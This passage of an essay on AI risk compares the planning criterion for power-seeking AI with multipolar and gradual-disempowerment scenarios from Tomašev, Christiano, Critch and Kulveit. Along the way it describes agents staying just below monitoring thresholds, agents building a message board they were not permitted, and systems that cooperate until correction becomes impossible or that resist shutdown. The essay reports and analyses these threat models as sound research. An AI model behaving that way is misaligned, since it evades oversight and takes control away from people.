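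- Human and automated monitors would look for groups that were becoming too capable. They would keep some of their warning thresholds secret, so that agents couldn't stay just below them.
- Outside institutions would assign liability, require insurance and prevent any group from gathering too much power.

Tomašev and colleagues say the layers would be strong if they mostly failed for different reasons. For example, if each layer independently missed one danger in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. If all four layers missed the same dangers, one in ten would get through.

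Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than they can interpret a model's reasoning. The Hugging Face incident weakens this hope, since OpenAI's agents built a message board they weren't supposed to have. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge other difficulties. The market is useful only if it affects the outside world, but every connection to that world is a possible escape route. Human reviewers might not be able to keep up. Safety checks could make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones, and a powerful group could take over the bodies that enforce the rules.

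### Competition as the driving force

*Distributional AGI Safety* mostly implies that inspectors should examine a larger system. A harder problem for the planning criterion is that people might lose control through competition, even if no system planned it.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways this could happen. In the first, AI greatly improves people's ability to pursue goals they can measure, but helps less with what they really care about. A police force can reduce complaints by preventing crime or by discouraging people from complaining, and trial and error judged only by the number of complaints may favor whichever is easier. Companies and legislators likewise learn to produce good figures. People correct the worst abuses for a while, but eventually they need AI to make the corrections too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Many people do get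 richer, and people may never all agree that things have gone wrong.

This can happen on a small scale without AI. A gym chain might try different telephone menus and keep any change that reduces cancellations. After two years, members might hardly be able to find out how to leave, although no manager asked for a menu that would trap them.

Christiano's second story is about patterns of behavior that spread because they gain influence, as a company obsessed with growth might. Developers who select AI systems for good performance could accidentally select some that perform well only because this gets them more influence. Such systems might behave well until a war or natural disaster made correction impossible, and then stop cooperating. He thinks the danger is the same whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across an economy. These systems understand the world and adapt their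 actions to their goals, so Carlsmith would count them as planners, and only the first story seriously challenges the planning criterion.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared handing work over to AI to hiring 100 billion employees. He said people might later want to reverse the change, but by then almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose the reversal.

### The Production Web

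*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, focuses on the process behind such changes. Critch calls a process "agent-agnostic" if it can continue no matter which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and she catches up. The group still gets there even though different people may lead at different times.

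Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that roles and market structure may explain an outcome better than the choices of particular firms do. For example, whether a market has monopolies or effective regulators could matter more than what any one company decides.

Critch's main story is about a group of companies he calls the Production Web.

1. Companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that refuse fall behind.
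2. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, faster than banks and regulators can follow.
3. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm.
4. They no longer need people, and gradually use up things that people need to survive, such as farmland and oxygen.

In a second version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, the banks keep up by automating themselves. Each version ends the same way because competition keeps rewarding faster production. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, though he advises against calling it an agent. He thinks that if we identified the loop, we could predict that machines will replace people, even without knowing which company will go first. He would try to give AI systems strong preferences against harming people and also to reduce the competitive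 pressure.

The Production Web is not a clear case of an unplanned catastrophe, because its companies sound like planners with faulty objectives. They negotiate deals, have objectives left over from their software's training, and own facilities so well defended that people can't shut them down. Carlsmith's argument covers cases where many such systems together disempower people, without any one of them taking over. Competition may have led people to give up control, but the companies' plans help explain why people can't get it back.

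If the companies did what their shareholders wanted, the story would need a different ending or a further cause. An obedient company could automate just as fully and trade just as quickly, but its shareholders would presumably want to survive. Each company might contribute so little to the damage that stopping alone would achieve nothing, but its owners could still press for a common rule, with AI advisers to help them negotiate it. Critch's third version suggests they might fail because some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

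### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system tried to seize power. They point out that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them, and formal controls such as voting may weaken too. The losses can reinforce one another, because whoever gains economic power can use it to influence politics and culture.

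Suppose a state collects $100 billion a year in tax, $80 billion of it from workers. If half of them stop work for a year and pay no tax, the state loses $40 billion. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and workers pay only $10 billion, the same strike costs the state $5 billion. The workers can still strike, but the government has much less reason to listen. The East India Company's directors similarly found it harder to restrain their governors once Indian taxes could pay for the army.

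Ryan Greenblatt replied to Kulveit and colleagues that he doubted this would happen if developers could cheaply build AI systems that do what their designers intend. People could ask such systems how to protect their interests and then act on the advice. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the workers in the example may know exactly what they want and still have nothing to bargain with. This is a strong reply for people who own little. But if a few officials and owners still controlled the AI systems, most people would have lost power to other people. That would be a different kind of disaster from the one in Carlsmith's argument, which concerns AI systems that people no longer control.

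Others may doubt that a loss of control would be so bad. People already deal with companies and governments that know more than they do, and most live far better than people did before such institutions existed. But they gained these benefits while the institutions needed their work, so the past is an uncertain guide to what would happen once that need is gone.

States that live on oil revenue are probably the closest precedent, since they can pay for much of what they do without heavy taxes. Some have ignored their citizens' wishes, but Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, has remained one. Oil money therefore doesn't always destroy popular control, though even a rich oil state still needs people as police officers, nurses and soldiers.

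### What a wider criterion would gain and lose

Carlsmith considers dropping the language of agency and talking only about AI systems that cause catastrophes. This would cover every case, but it wouldn't explain why anyone should expect a catastrophe. He thinks instrumental convergence gives the best explanation where AI systems seek power, and that it is most convincing if the systems plan. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the harm from systems that don't seek power.

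Christiano and Kulveit suggest that people might notice too late because the figures looked good, or might notice in time but no longer have the means to act. The response to cigarettes was slow, but people never lost the means to act.

The criteria also lead to different predictions about obstacles. A planner may move its money before investigators freeze its bank account. If regulators close one company in a competitive industry, its rivals will probably take over its customers, but only after it has closed. People therefore have more time to respond to competition, but removing one participant won't be enough.

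A wider test would also raise more false alarms. Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 institutions, 10 of which would eventually take control away from people. The whole-system test flags 70 institutions, including 7 of the dangerous ones, while the any-process test flags 800, including all 10. Follow-up inspections would then find a real danger in one of every ten institutions flagged by the whole-system test but only one in eighty flagged by the any-process test, and inspectors using the any-process test may run out of time before they reach the worst cases.

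Critch's control loops could restore some of the predictive force if people describe them precisely. Economists could check within a few years whether companies that keep human managers lose customers to those that don't, whereas the claim that "competition may disempower humanity" is compatible with almost anything that happens. If the companies with human managers did just as well, we would have less reason to expect competition to disempower humanity.

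It therefore seems better to keep the planning criterion, apply it to whole groups, and ask separately whether people could still reverse unplanned changes. For example, a government that automated its tax office could keep enough trained staff to run the office by hand, and have them do so for a week every year. If they could no longer manage it, the government would find out while it still had time to hire more staff.
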